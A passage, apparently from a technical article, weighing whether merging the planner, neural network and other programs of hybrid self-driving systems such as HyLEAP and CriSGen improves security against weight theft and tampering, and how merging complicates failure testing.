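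Merging programs can remove many of the links between them. Six programs that all exchange data with each other have 15 links (6 × 5 / 2). Merging four of them into one leaves three programs and three links. Developers then have fewer links to encrypt and fewer certificates to manage, tasks that robot developers often find too burdensome. Banerjee and colleagues warn that the attack surface grows as developers combine more models and software.

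However, the data still exist inside the block. A thief with administrator rights can read them from memory, as Naskar did with weights on a Jetson module. Merging may even help a thief who gets in through a software fault. Banerjee and colleagues list malicious packages and errors that let a program read beyond the memory it should use among the common causes of leaks in AI software. If the library that opens pictures runs as a separate program, a memory error of this kind in the library exposes only that program's data. In a single block, it might also expose the planner's rules and the network's weights.

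A single program may also run on more than one chip. If HyLEAP's developers merged its planner and network but still ran the network on a separate GPU, a thief could intercept the pictures and values sent between the chips.

### Parts that resist merging

CriSGen shows how difficult merging can be. It relies on REDUCE, an algebra program that other people develop. CriSGen's developers could build a copy of REDUCE into their own program, but they would then have to add every later correction themselves or keep using an old version with known faults.

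The driving simulator, which turns CriSGen's scenes into sensor data for the car and returns the car's manoeuvres, is an even harder case. Müller and colleagues concede that developers generally can't merge it with the rest because it is a stand-alone program. They recommend authentication and encryption for its links instead. This weakens their claim that merging is the only remedy for the symbolic programs, because if encryption is good enough for the link to the simulator, it should also be good enough for the link to REDUCE.

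Separate programs are also easier to replace. If HyLEAP's developers had built the OpenDS simulator into a single program with the rest of the system, they would have had to take that program apart when they moved to CARLA.

Merging makes most sense for programs that one team writes and always updates together. In CriSGen, these might include the steps that replace details of a scene with unknowns and translate the result into a formal model. The team could keep REDUCE separate but run it on the same machine, pass the formulas through memory instead of the shared file system, and delete any intermediate files. Someone listening on the network would then see none of this exchange, and the team could still update REDUCE. For stronger protection, the team could put all the symbolic programs in one protected virtual machine.

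### Testing a sealed system

Merging also makes it harder to diagnose a system's failure. Müller and colleagues themselves call for test procedures that can show whether the planner is corrupt, the learner is corrupt, or someone has attacked the exchange between them. These tests would be part of certifying a system's security, and they are difficult to run when the planner and learner are merged.

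Suppose a car built like HyLEAP brakes too late, and a tester replays the scene. A collision was five steps away, so the network should have returned a value of about −904. If it returned 300, the network is faulty. If it sent −904 but the planner received 300, someone or something changed the value in transit. If the planner received −904 and still chose to accelerate, the tester should examine the planner. If the network and planner were sealed in one block, the tester would see only that the car braked too late.

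The developer could add a test port, but this would bring back the interface that the merger removed. Disabling the port before selling the car would protect the data, but an accident investigator might need the port later. The developer could instead leave a port that opens only with an examiner's key, but would then have to protect that key as carefully as the model.
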